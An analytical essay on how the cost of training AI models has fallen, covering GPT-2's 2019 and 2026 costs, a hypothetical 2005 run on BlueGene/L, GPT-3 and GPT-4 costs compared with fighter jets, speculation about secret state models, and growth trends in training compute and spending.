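The rates for AI chips are not unusual by historical standards. Epoch AI lists an older series by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the speed per dollar of general-purpose processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or about 35% a year. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), who counted instructions of all kinds instead of floating-point operations, found that speed per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, or grew 54% a year. The machines for breaking DES improved by roughly 27% to 38% a year when the prices were comparable.

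For AI training, 30%, 41% and 49% a year are reasonable slow, middle and fast growth rates. The slow rate is Rahman's estimate, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 32-bit figure is almost the same. The middle rate is Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit figure. It agrees with the growth in 16-bit arithmetic from the P100 to the GB300, and with the growth of Epoch AI's sales-weighted average from its first quarter to its last. The fast rate is the trend that Epoch AI fitted to that average and now uses as its headline figure. The table shows what a training run with hardware costs of $100 million today would have cost in earlier years, with a row for work limited by memory bandwidth.

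| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | One year earlier | Three years earlier | Five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 30% | $130 million | $220 million | $371 million |
| Middle, 41% | $141 million | $280 million | $557 million |
| Fast, 49% | $149 million | $331 million | $734 million |
| Limited by memory bandwidth, 8% | $108 million | $126 million | $147 million |

These figures are based on purchase prices, which rental prices may not follow, and they assume that the buyer already knew the method. The middle rate is the best default for a run in 16-bit arithmetic. The fast rate suits developers who can use each new number format as it comes out, but it is based on only three years of data. Its confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, which would put the cost five years earlier between $465 million and $1.26 billion.

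## GPT-2: its cost in 2019 and 2026, and whether it was possible in 2005

GPT-2 is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could write coherent paragraphs and answer simple questions about a passage, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). People have since trained models of about the same quality several times, so we can compare the price over time, as with the DES search. Unlike the DES search, matching GPT-2 later took far fewer operations.

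In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Using nanochat, his open-source training program, he trained a slightly better model for about $73, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. The new model's CORE score, an average over 22 tests, was 0.2585, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. The cost had fallen 589-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

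### What $8 an hour paid for

TechTarget reported that Google rented out TPUs by the board, each with four dual-core chips. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* gives a price of $32 an hour for 32 v3 cores, so a board cost $8 an hour. OpenAI used 256 cores, according to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*. That is 32 boards, or 128 chips, and Synced (2019) gives the same price of $256 an hour. Karpathy's total for a week of training is therefore correct, but his 32 "chips" were boards, and a single chip cost $2 an hour.

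The one-week training time is less certain, because OpenAI did not publish the duration. The $43,000 figure appears, followed by a question mark, in a discussion that sharemywin started on *Ask HN* in 2019. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, a common estimate, 32 boards at 30% utilisation would have finished in about three days, for $18,000. The cost would then have fallen about 240-fold.

The $43,000 was also a nominal price, because Google Cloud told customers in *Cloud TPU pricing* that they could not combine separately rented boards for one job. A connected group of boards required either an evaluation quota from Google or a commitment of at least a year. At the one-year rate that Data Center Knowledge quotes for 32 cores, 256 cores would have cost about $1.4 million. Neither the $43,000 nor the $73 includes trial runs. To account for them, one participant in the forum discussion suggested multiplying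 the cost of GPT-2 by 10 or 100.

### Dividing up the fall

The 2019 run took 21,504 chip-hours and the 2026 run took 24.3, 884 times fewer, though the price of a chip-hour rose from $2 to about $3. Faster chips explain part of the saving. A TPU v3 had a peak speed of about 105 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. At these prices, a dollar bought 6.3 times as many operations at peak speed in 2026 as in 2019. The remaining 94-fold saving came from better software, data and methods.

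Dividing that factor further requires the number of operations in each run. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 2026 run, so each H100 averaged 494 trillion FLOP/s, or 50% of its peak. Only estimates are available for GPT-2. The blogger dynomight collected four, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lowest counts a single pass over the text, although OpenAI made several. Dynomight settled on 10²¹ FLOP. The table uses that figure and assumes that training lasted a week.

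| | 2019 | January 2026 | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | 1.5 times higher |
| Peak speed per chip | 105 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 9.4 times lower |
| Utilisation | 12% | 50% | 4.1 times lower |
| Operations | 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 23 times lower |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 589 times lower |

If the figure is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP instead, the number of operations fell 58-fold and utilisation improved only 1.6-fold, but the product of the two is still 94.

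If hardware price-performance grows 37% a year, between the slow and middle rates for AI chips, it improves ninefold in seven years. A forecaster who used that rate in 2019 would have expected GPT-2 to cost about $4,700 in 2026. The hardware forecast would have been reasonable, since price-performance actually rose 6.3-fold, or 30% a year. But the cost forecast would have missed most of the fall, because people learned to reach the same score with a small fraction of the computation.

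Karpathy had also replicated GPT-2 in 2024, for $672. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind a 2025 paper on algorithmic progress, divides the saving up to then into factors of roughly 10 from hardware, 3 from fewer operations and 2.25 from better use of the chips. The hardware figure is too high because it uses the H100's rated speed with sparsity, which is double the speed available to ordinary training. Correcting this reduces the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the factor for better use of the chips to about 4.5. According to the essay, some of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

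Between 2024 and January 2026 the cost fell another ninefold, although the rent of an H100 fell only from $3.44 to about $3 an hour. In early March, contributors to nanochat cut the training time to 2.02 hours and the cost to $48, mainly by changing the training text, according to GitHub's *nanochat* page. That was a drop of a third in five weeks, which nobody could have predicted from trends in chip prices.

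### How fast methods improve

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Parker Whitfill has since argued that this total may be about ten times too high, because the newer models in the data also used more compute, so the effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate.

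Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the features' separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold, so multiplying published improvements together can exaggerate progress. Even after including innovations from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

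Most of the rest depends on scale. Before 2017, a leading design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. GPT-2 uses the transformer, which processes the words of a passage in parallel during training. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The extrapolation is long, since none of the experimental models had more than 29 million parameters.

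In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, values such contests because the public record shows roughly how much human effort each gain took. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that 36 people submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time about 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations.

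The improvement averages 6.6-fold a year over the 22 months of the contest. The essay instead averages it over the seven years since GPT-2, on the assumption that the starting recipe still represented GPT-2's methods, and gets 1.6-fold a year. The longer period gives a better estimate of how fast the whole field improves, because a contest can quickly gather ideas that took years to accumulate, and contestants can tune their methods to one small model and one target.

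| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Same research, models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155 | 1.6 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, same data | 2019–2026 | 30 | 1.6 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with a rough allowance for better data | 2019–2026 | 300 | 2.2 |
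| GPT-2 to nanochat, operations only | 2019–2026 | 23 to 58 | 1.6 to 1.8 |

For models of GPT-2's size, a reduction of 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year fits the evidence. The higher estimates for large models may be right, but they rest on extrapolation or on comparing published models that differ in many ways.

### Who gains from cheaper training

A student can afford to train GPT-2 now that the cost has fallen from $43,000 to $73, and the same improvements also help anyone who still has $43,000 to spend. At nanochat's speed and rental price, $43,000 bought about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in January 2026, or 25 times the operations used to train GPT-2. Better training methods also made each operation more useful.

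Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access and performance effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In one of their examples of wider access, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They still expect large buyers to stay ahead because of the performance effect.

That expectation assumes that performance can still improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and small buyers can catch up when there is so little left to gain. The expectation also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. The three authors think that relaxing this assumption favours large buyers even more, because large buyers have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their own discoveries private.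 Gundlach and colleagues add that the most valuable methods save a larger share of the compute in larger runs, so progress reaches small buyers more slowly than an average rate suggests.

Small buyers can also skip training if a developer releases the trained parameters. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The smallest version is now free on Hugging Face, which counts about 10 million downloads of it a month.

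### Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

Dynomight asked why GPT-2 did not appear in 2005, when a computer fast enough to train it already existed. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, was the fastest computer in the world from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so

10²¹ FLOP ÷ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

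This estimate is close to a best case, because the speed comes from a standard benchmark that solves linear equations, and a new kind of program would have run more slowly. At 30% of that speed, training would have taken about four and a half months, or most of a year if GPT-2 took 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It would still have been possible if the laboratory had given up its weapons work on the machine for that long.

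Limited memory would have made the training harder to program, but not impossible. Training with Adam, a widely used method for adjusting parameters, typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 gigabytes for GPT-2, plus space for intermediate results. Fitting this in memory was awkward even in 2019, when *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reported that the model and Adam together did not fit on a TPU v3. BlueGene/L had much more memory in total, but it was spread over 65,536 nodes with about half a gigabyte each. Programmers would have had to split the model over at least 50 nodes and keep data moving between them.

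It is less certain that a team in 2005 could have gathered the training text. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and Reddit only opened in 2005. A reader of dynomight's essay doubted that anyone could have gathered enough good text by then. The web was already large and 40 gigabytes was easy to store, so the difficulty would have been choosing the pages. A team could have used newspapers, books and hand-picked sites, probably with a somewhat worse result.

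Dynomight gives $290 million for BlueGene/L, though that figure may cover more than this one machine. If that sum is spread evenly over the four years when it was the fastest computer, 41 days would cost $8 million and four and a half months would cost $27 million. Using the rule to project $43,000 back 14 years, at 30% to 49% a year, gives $1.7 million to $11 million. That is fairly close, considering that the TPUs of 2019 were designed for neural networks and BlueGene/L was not. A large company or a government could have paid any of these sums.

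Nobody could have bought the method in 2005. Dynomight lists what researchers lacked then, including the transformer, Adam, techniques that keep training stable and modern ways of dividing text into tokens. They did have the LSTM, but estimates of the transformer's advantage over it in the late 2010s run from about 20-fold to 77-fold. An LSTM of similar accuracy might therefore have occupied BlueGene/L for two to nine years, even at full benchmark speed. With the nanochat recipe and its training text, a team could have used BlueGene/L to match GPT-2's score in less than a week, at 30% of full speed.

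### Whether the methods could have come sooner

A computation is a specific list of operations on specific data. Someone who had the list that produced GPT-2 could very probably have paid to run it in 2005, for millions of dollars. But a capability, such as writing coherent paragraphs, is available only to someone who knows which computation produces it. The formulas for estimating a computation's price in another year therefore apply to a capability only if we assume that someone that year knew which computation to run.

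Dynomight argues that cheap compute helped produce the missing knowledge. As computing got cheaper, researchers could try more demanding models. Promising results attracted more people and money, which led to more experiments and ideas. The essay contrasts this with the Moon landing. In 1961 the US government knew the physics and wanted the result, so it could pay for a plan. Around 2000, researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how useful the models would be, so nobody could have justified spending millions on a single attempt.

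Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this explanation some support. Their comparison of LSTMs and transformers starts at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the transformer's advantage grows from there. An H100 running at nanochat's speed does 10¹⁶ operations in 20 seconds, but a desktop computer of 2005 would have needed weeks, and discovering a design takes many such attempts. Even small improvements can take a lot of computing. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, to cut the steps in one version of the contest by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. At $3 an hour, that would be $42,000, about what GPT-2 cost to train.

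The opposing view is that researchers could have found the methods sooner if they had known what to look for. Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and, a thousand years later, people rebuild the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a statistical model that generates useful text. Dynomight thinks they would build one with less advanced computers than we did, but calls this debatable. *GPT-2005*, a reply to Dynomight's essay, likewise argues that the 2010s had a hardware overhang, meaning that affordable machines could have supported much larger models than anyone had built, but researchers "didn't know that they could" train them.

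The two views are partly compatible, because a lack of computing made the methods harder to find and people also lacked the confidence to use the computing they had. The transformer's eightfold advantage is large enough to notice and already appears in fairly small runs, and universities and companies in 2005 had clusters much faster than a desktop. A determined, well-funded group might therefore have reached GPT-2 several years before 2019. Success in 2005 would have been much less likely, because the group would have needed to develop the design, the training method and the software before the machine to run them was available.

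## ChatGPT and the fighter jet: who could have paid for it earlier

A military that could have paid for ChatGPT years before OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022 might still have been unable to build the model behind it. People sometimes argue that a military could have had ChatGPT that early, because training the model cost no more than a fighter jet or two. This case needs no machine as rare as BlueGene/L, and most of the sums are small for a large government, but the estimated cost of a single model can vary almost fiftyfold depending on what the estimate includes.

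### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost

The first version of ChatGPT ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI has never published that model's cost or training compute, so estimates have to come from the models before and after it, GPT-3 from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 300 times the usual estimate for GPT-2. The best-known estimate of its price, $4.6 million, comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Lambda assumed that a V100 GPU would perform 28 trillion FLOP/s, so the run would take 355 chip-years. It then applied the lowest cloud price it could find, about $1.48 an hour. That price required a three-year commitment, so a customer who wanted the chips for a single month would have paid more.

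Cottier and colleagues instead counted the value the machines lost during both the experiments and the final training run. By this method, the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 was $4 million, and of GPT-4, $90 million. The table compares this method with others.

| What the figure covers | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | about $2 million | $40 million |
| Final run, rented | $4.6 million | about $80 million |
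| All development, amortised hardware only | $4 million | $90 million |
| All development, with staff and energy | $6–9 million | $140–190 million |
| Buying the cluster | about $94 million | $800 million |

Several of these entries are calculated from the study's averages. Total compute was typically 2.2 times that of the final run, which gives the first figure for GPT-3. Rental costs were about twice amortised costs, which gives the $80 million for GPT-4. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of full development costs, which gives the row that includes staff. The figure for the GPT-3 cluster is based on an assumed training time of 33 days, the median in the study's data. Training GPT-3 in that time would take about 3,900 V100s at $11,458 each, plus servers and networking. For a newcomer, such as a military, the price of the cluster matters most.

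The staff costs are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited on each model, 25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on it and earned $330,000 a year, including shares. The amortised figures are also imprecise. The 90% range for models trained on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4's final run. Purchase prices are reliable to within about a factor of two.

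The study had a few known costs to check its methods against. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, lists 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave an estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million, so the rental method, the simpler of the two, came closer in this case.

Ben Cottier, the study's first author, had estimated much higher costs for GPT-3 in 2022. He put the final run at $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and all the compute for the project at $49 million. The $49 million is twelve times the later estimate of $4 million, which covers only the machines' loss of value and assumes fewer experiments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. He did not say what that included, but it is compatible with the estimate for all development.

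Developers have published little about the cost of newer models. The final training run of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in late 2023, cost an estimated $30 million, amortised. That is less than GPT-4's, partly because Google designs its own chips. Cottier and colleagues priced these at about $5,000 each, less than half of what they thought a comparable GPU would cost. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,384 H100s. At $30,000 a chip, these would have cost about $1 billion with their servers and network. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

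### Comparing a model with an aircraft

The F-35 cost an average of $140 million, excluding development and upkeep, when it became ready for operations in 2016, according to *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Frank Kendall, as Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that the next piloted fighter would cost $300 million and that an uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside it would cost $25 million to $30 million. Warships cost far more; the US Navy's newest aircraft carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, cost about $13 billion.

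The price of an F-35 buys a jet that the air force can fly for decades, so the matching figure for a model is the purchase price of its cluster. GPT-3's cluster cost about two-thirds as much as an F-35, and GPT-4's cost as much as five or six. The popular comparison uses the cost of a training run instead. The price of one F-35 would cover 30 runs of GPT-3 at Lambda's price, or three and a half runs of GPT-4 at the amortised cost.

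That comparison excludes development costs on both sides. According to leaked figures, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT. The total of $545 million is about 6% of the $9 billion that, according to CSIS, the US Defense Department is investing in the uncrewed aircraft programme.

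A government might also have paid more than OpenAI did for the same result. CSIS gives the example of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which cost $400 million to develop, including its smaller predecessor. NASA used its own cost model to estimate that developing the rocket would have cost $3.98 billion in NASA's usual way, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. Nobody has made a similar estimate for a language model. If the higher estimate's roughly tenfold increase applied to OpenAI, its 2022 budget would become $5.4 billion, which the United States could still afford but most countries could not.

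Running costs are harder to compare. The US Government Accountability Office estimated the lifetime upkeep of the whole F-35 fleet at $1.58 trillion. In December 2022, Cottier estimated that even the largest practical use of a model like GPT-3 would need only $2.6 million of computing, and concluded that using models was much cheaper than developing them. He changed his mind in February 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted a huge number of users. A military would have had far fewer users, so his first estimate may be about right for a secret ChatGPT.

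The year also matters, because jets get more expensive while computing gets cheaper. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a former US defence official, found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or 12% a year before adjusting for inflation. CSIS finds that the rise has continued. If computing per dollar grows 41% a year, the middle rate for AI chips, then the amount of computing you could buy for the price of a new fighter grows 58% a year (1.12 × 1.41 = 1.58). Five years earlier, the price of a jet would have bought about a tenth as much computing. The 58% is a long-run average, since fighter prices jump when a new generation arrives.

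### GPT-3 on earlier chips

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. Cottier and colleagues list prices and speeds for the chips that came before and after the V100, so the same run can be priced on each. The table assumes that every chip would have reached 22% of its peak speed, as in Lambda's estimate, and that training would have lasted 33 days. Costs include servers and networking.

| Chip | Released | Price per chip | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Chips needed | Cost of the cluster |
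|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | $5,000 | 8 (32-bit) | 61,000 | $620 million |
| P100 | June 2016 | $5,699 | 19 | 26,000 | $280 million |
| V100 | March 2018 | $11,458 | 125 | 3,900 | $94 million |
| A100 | May 2020 | $15,000 | 312 | 1,600 | $48 million |

In 2016, a cluster for GPT-3 would have cost about as much as two F-35s. Projecting the V100 price back to June 2016 at 41% a year gives only about $170 million, which is too low because the P100 had no tensor cores. But the table probably overstates the cost of the P100 cluster, since a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. At 50% utilisation, the cluster would have cost $125 million.

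The P100 would have caused other difficulties. Training GPT-3 at 16 bytes per parameter takes 2.8 trillion bytes of memory, plus space for intermediate results. Each P100 has 16 gigabytes, so programmers would have had to split the model across at least 175 of them. Nvidia didn't publish Megatron-LM, its software for doing this, until September 2019. It is also doubtful whether Nvidia could have delivered 26,000 P100s in the chip's first year.

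None of this matters for a buyer in 2018, because the V100 was already on sale. Anyone with $94 million could have ordered the hardware for GPT-3 two years before OpenAI announced the model. So the price of computing does not explain why GPT-3 appeared in 2020 rather than 2018.

### What large companies could afford in 2020

Shortly after GPT-3 came out, the researcher Andy Jones argued that the world was in a hardware overhang. He put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. He thought a company of that size could spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger once its executives believed that language models would make money. He expected such projects within months.

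Jones also checked whether there were enough chips. He assumed GPT-3 needed 500 chip-years, so 500 V100s could train it in a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost $5 million, which he estimated at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. If several companies each built something 100 times larger, they could use up the supply, and Nvidia could not raise production much within months. Training GPT-3 in 33 days instead of a year would take 5,500 chips at once, or 11% of a quarter's sales. Nvidia could have filled one such order, but not a dozen at once.

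Jones suggested that the lowest possible price was far below $5 million. A gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost about $1,000 and had roughly the same peak speed as a V100. He calculated that a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $25 on such cards, compared with about $1,000 on V100s. GPT-3 took about 3,600 such days, so training it on the cards would have cost $91,000. But the $25 figure is based on the cards' peak speed, while the V100 figure is based on roughly the speed that V100s reached in practice. At 22% of peak, the cost would be about $400,000. Even that is optimistic, because gaming cards have less memory and slow connections to one another, and Jones suspected that there would be other bottlenecks.

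The projects Jones expected did not arrive on time, because companies did not want them as soon as he had thought. Nine months later, he called his own essay "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that persuading the people with the budgets had proved much harder than he had expected. He still believed that companies could afford far larger models, and he was right. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing OpenAI's best model rose 22-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out almost three years apart.

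Google is the clearest example, since its researchers had invented the transformer and it had more computing power than OpenAI. A former Google engineer who had worked on language models told Cottier that labs like Google's clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that she was not sure it would have been a priority.

### How long others took to copy GPT-3

In a 2022 study, Cottier traced what happened once everyone knew that GPT-3 worked. By September 2022 he had found 13 models of its kind, including GPT-3 itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was the first to surpass GPT-3. It had started work on large language models before GPT-3 came out, and it finished training its model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's announcement. Google's other researchers took about 18 months.

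The first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier at first accepted it as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on 14 tests. He later added that it was very probably much less capable overall.

Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 of training, and had a core team of 11. So Meta was not working on the copy for most of the 23 months. Cottier estimated that the final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of his estimate for GPT-3. Meta used A100s, which have two and a half times the V100's peak speed and cost about the same to rent when he compared them. It also reported 47% utilisation, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilisation account for a factor of 5.6 in the cost difference.

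All 13 models came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships that included one. Cottier concluded that the greatest obstacle for everyone else was getting enough compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that set out to copy GPT-3, had the people, and a cloud company gave it free use of its chips. But the chips were enough only to train a model with 20 billion parameters, using less than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

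Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier's model of this trade-off amounts to:

budget = cost at peak speed × (total compute ÷ final-run compute) × (price paid ÷ list price) ÷ utilisation

Renting A100s to train GPT-3 at the 2022 list price would have cost about $820,000 if the chips had run at peak speed. A leading laboratory might reach 50% utilisation, use twice the compute of the final run, including experiments, and pay 30% of the list price because it owns its machines, for a total of about $1 million. A small team with limited experience might reach 30% utilisation, use five times the compute of the final run, and pay 63% of the list price, for a total of $8.6 million. Cottier thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could train the model for $10 million.

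Cottier's conclusion that computing was the main obstacle is compatible with Jones's view that the cost was trivial, and with Cottier's own guess that thousands of companies and most states could afford it, if we consider who wanted the model. EleutherAI wanted it but could not pay, while most of those who could pay had no interest or no team. Few organisations had both the money and the people, and some of those still waited a year or more.

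### Whether a military could have had it sooner

OpenAI is an example of a buyer who got a model earlier by paying more. Cottier estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, using two readings of the trend in training compute and one researcher's opinion. The three estimates ranged from July 2020 to June 2022. Their weighted average was April 2021, 11 months (90% range 5 to 17) after GPT-3 actually appeared. He thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI was willing to spend more on one model than others were.

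A military with the same methods and a larger budget might have gained another year or two. The transformer dates from 2017 and suitable V100s from 2018, so a GPT-3 in late 2018 or 2019 looks physically and financially possible. Before 2017, a bigger budget would not have been enough because there was no suitable method, which would also have been the obstacle to building GPT-2 in 2005.

But a military planner in 2018 had little reason to ask for such a model. GPT-2 did not yet exist, and there was not much evidence that making a language model 100 times larger would make it useful. When a military buys a jet, it specifies in advance what the jet should do, and the manufacturer has built similar aircraft before. Ordering GPT-3 in 2018 would instead have meant spending roughly the price of an F-35 on an experiment whose result nobody could guarantee.

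Anyone who had built GPT-3 earlier would still have had to develop ChatGPT, which took OpenAI another two and a half years. During that time OpenAI trained newer models and taught them to follow instructions, using answers that people had written or rated. That work depended more on trial and error than on computing, so a military budget would have done less to speed it up.

### The question of secret state models

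Some people believe that a government did this anyway, and that the United States has secret models better than the companies' models. The US government has had such a lead before. In the 1960s and 1970s, its military was ahead of everyone else in most advanced technology. The National Security Agency had its pick of the best cryptographers and kept their discoveries to itself.

A model the size of GPT-3 would also have been easy to hide. GPT-3 took a team of 25 people, and Meta built a model of that size with 11. The 3,900 V100s in the calculation above would draw about 1.2 megawatts at 300 watts each, not counting servers and cooling. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until a year after finishing it, although its researchers normally publish their work. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secret projects of this kind, but he knew of none.

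A model ahead of the companies' best would have been much harder to hide. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, and a better model in 2023 would probably have needed more. The state would have had to buy close to a billion dollars' worth of chips from the few companies that make them. It would also have had to hire some of the few people who knew how to train such models, competing with companies that paid better and had more prestige in the field. No agency had a head start in language models comparable to the NSA's decades of work in cryptography.

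The publicly known involvement of governments in large language models up to 2022 was mostly sponsorship. French research agencies gave computing time worth about $3.4 million for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. In China, the government-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory supported models from Huawei and Baidu. These governments worked through companies and open collaborations that already had the expertise, and did so only after GPT-3.

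There is no public evidence that any government ever had a model ahead of the companies' best. This is only weak evidence that none did, because such a program would be secret, as it was with the NSA and DES. To break DES, though, the NSA needed only money and engineers, because the method was public and reading messages was its job. To build ChatGPT first, an agency would have had to discover the methods itself. It is quite believable that an agency secretly copied GPT-3 after 2020, but not that it secretly built such a model before then. Some agencies also likely use versions of company models with fewer restrictions than the public ones, but that doesn't mean they had the models earlier.

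### Company budgets in 2026

The comparison with military spending looks very different now. In September 2026, Fortune reported that Meta planned capital spending of $145 billion, more than the military budget of most countries. That sum would buy about 1,000 F-35s at the 2016 price, or 11 aircraft carriers like the Gerald R. Ford.

Such a budget pays for data centres that train and run many models over several years, so it is not the price of a single model. In 2018, a defence ministry could have given up one aircraft and paid for a larger training run than any laboratory had attempted. In 2026, Meta is the richer buyer, since most defence ministries could not match its capital spending even with their entire budgets.

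## Runs far larger than GPT-4: when they become affordable

A buyer whose budget grows can afford a given training run sooner than one who only waits for prices to fall. For the largest training runs, budgets have grown faster than prices have fallen, so a forecast of when someone will train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute depends mostly on how fast spending will grow.

### Growth in compute and in cost

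Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Compute for frontier models grew faster at first, then slowed to about 4.2-fold a year from around 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments were small for the machines researchers could afford, so they could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. It recommends 4-fold to 5-fold a year as a summary of the recent trend. Growth at those rates from GPT-3 in May 2020 would give between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

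Costs have grown more slowly. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Rental cost and the purchase price of the machines have each risen 2.5-fold a year. If the trend in amortised cost continues from GPT-4, the most expensive publicly announced run will cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Dividing growth in compute by growth in cost gives growth in compute per dollar:

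4 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.67

5 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.08

Developers therefore seem to have got 67% to 108% more compute per dollar each year, while the price-performance of AI chips improved by only 30% to 49% a year. If chips improved at the middle rate of 41%, other factors must have added a further 18% to 48% a year.

Better utilisation could supply some of it. Utilisation more than doubled between GPT-3 and Meta's copy two years later, but it can't exceed 100%, so that gain can't continue for long. Lower precision also helps. Cottier and colleagues took their chip trend from 32-bit arithmetic and did not estimate the one-time gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, but the middle rate already includes most of those gains.

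Some of the gap may come from the cost estimates. Excluding Google's chips, whose prices are estimates, costs rise 2.9-fold a year and compute per dollar rises 38% to 72% a year, a range that overlaps with the chip trend. The compute and cost trends also cover different models and years.

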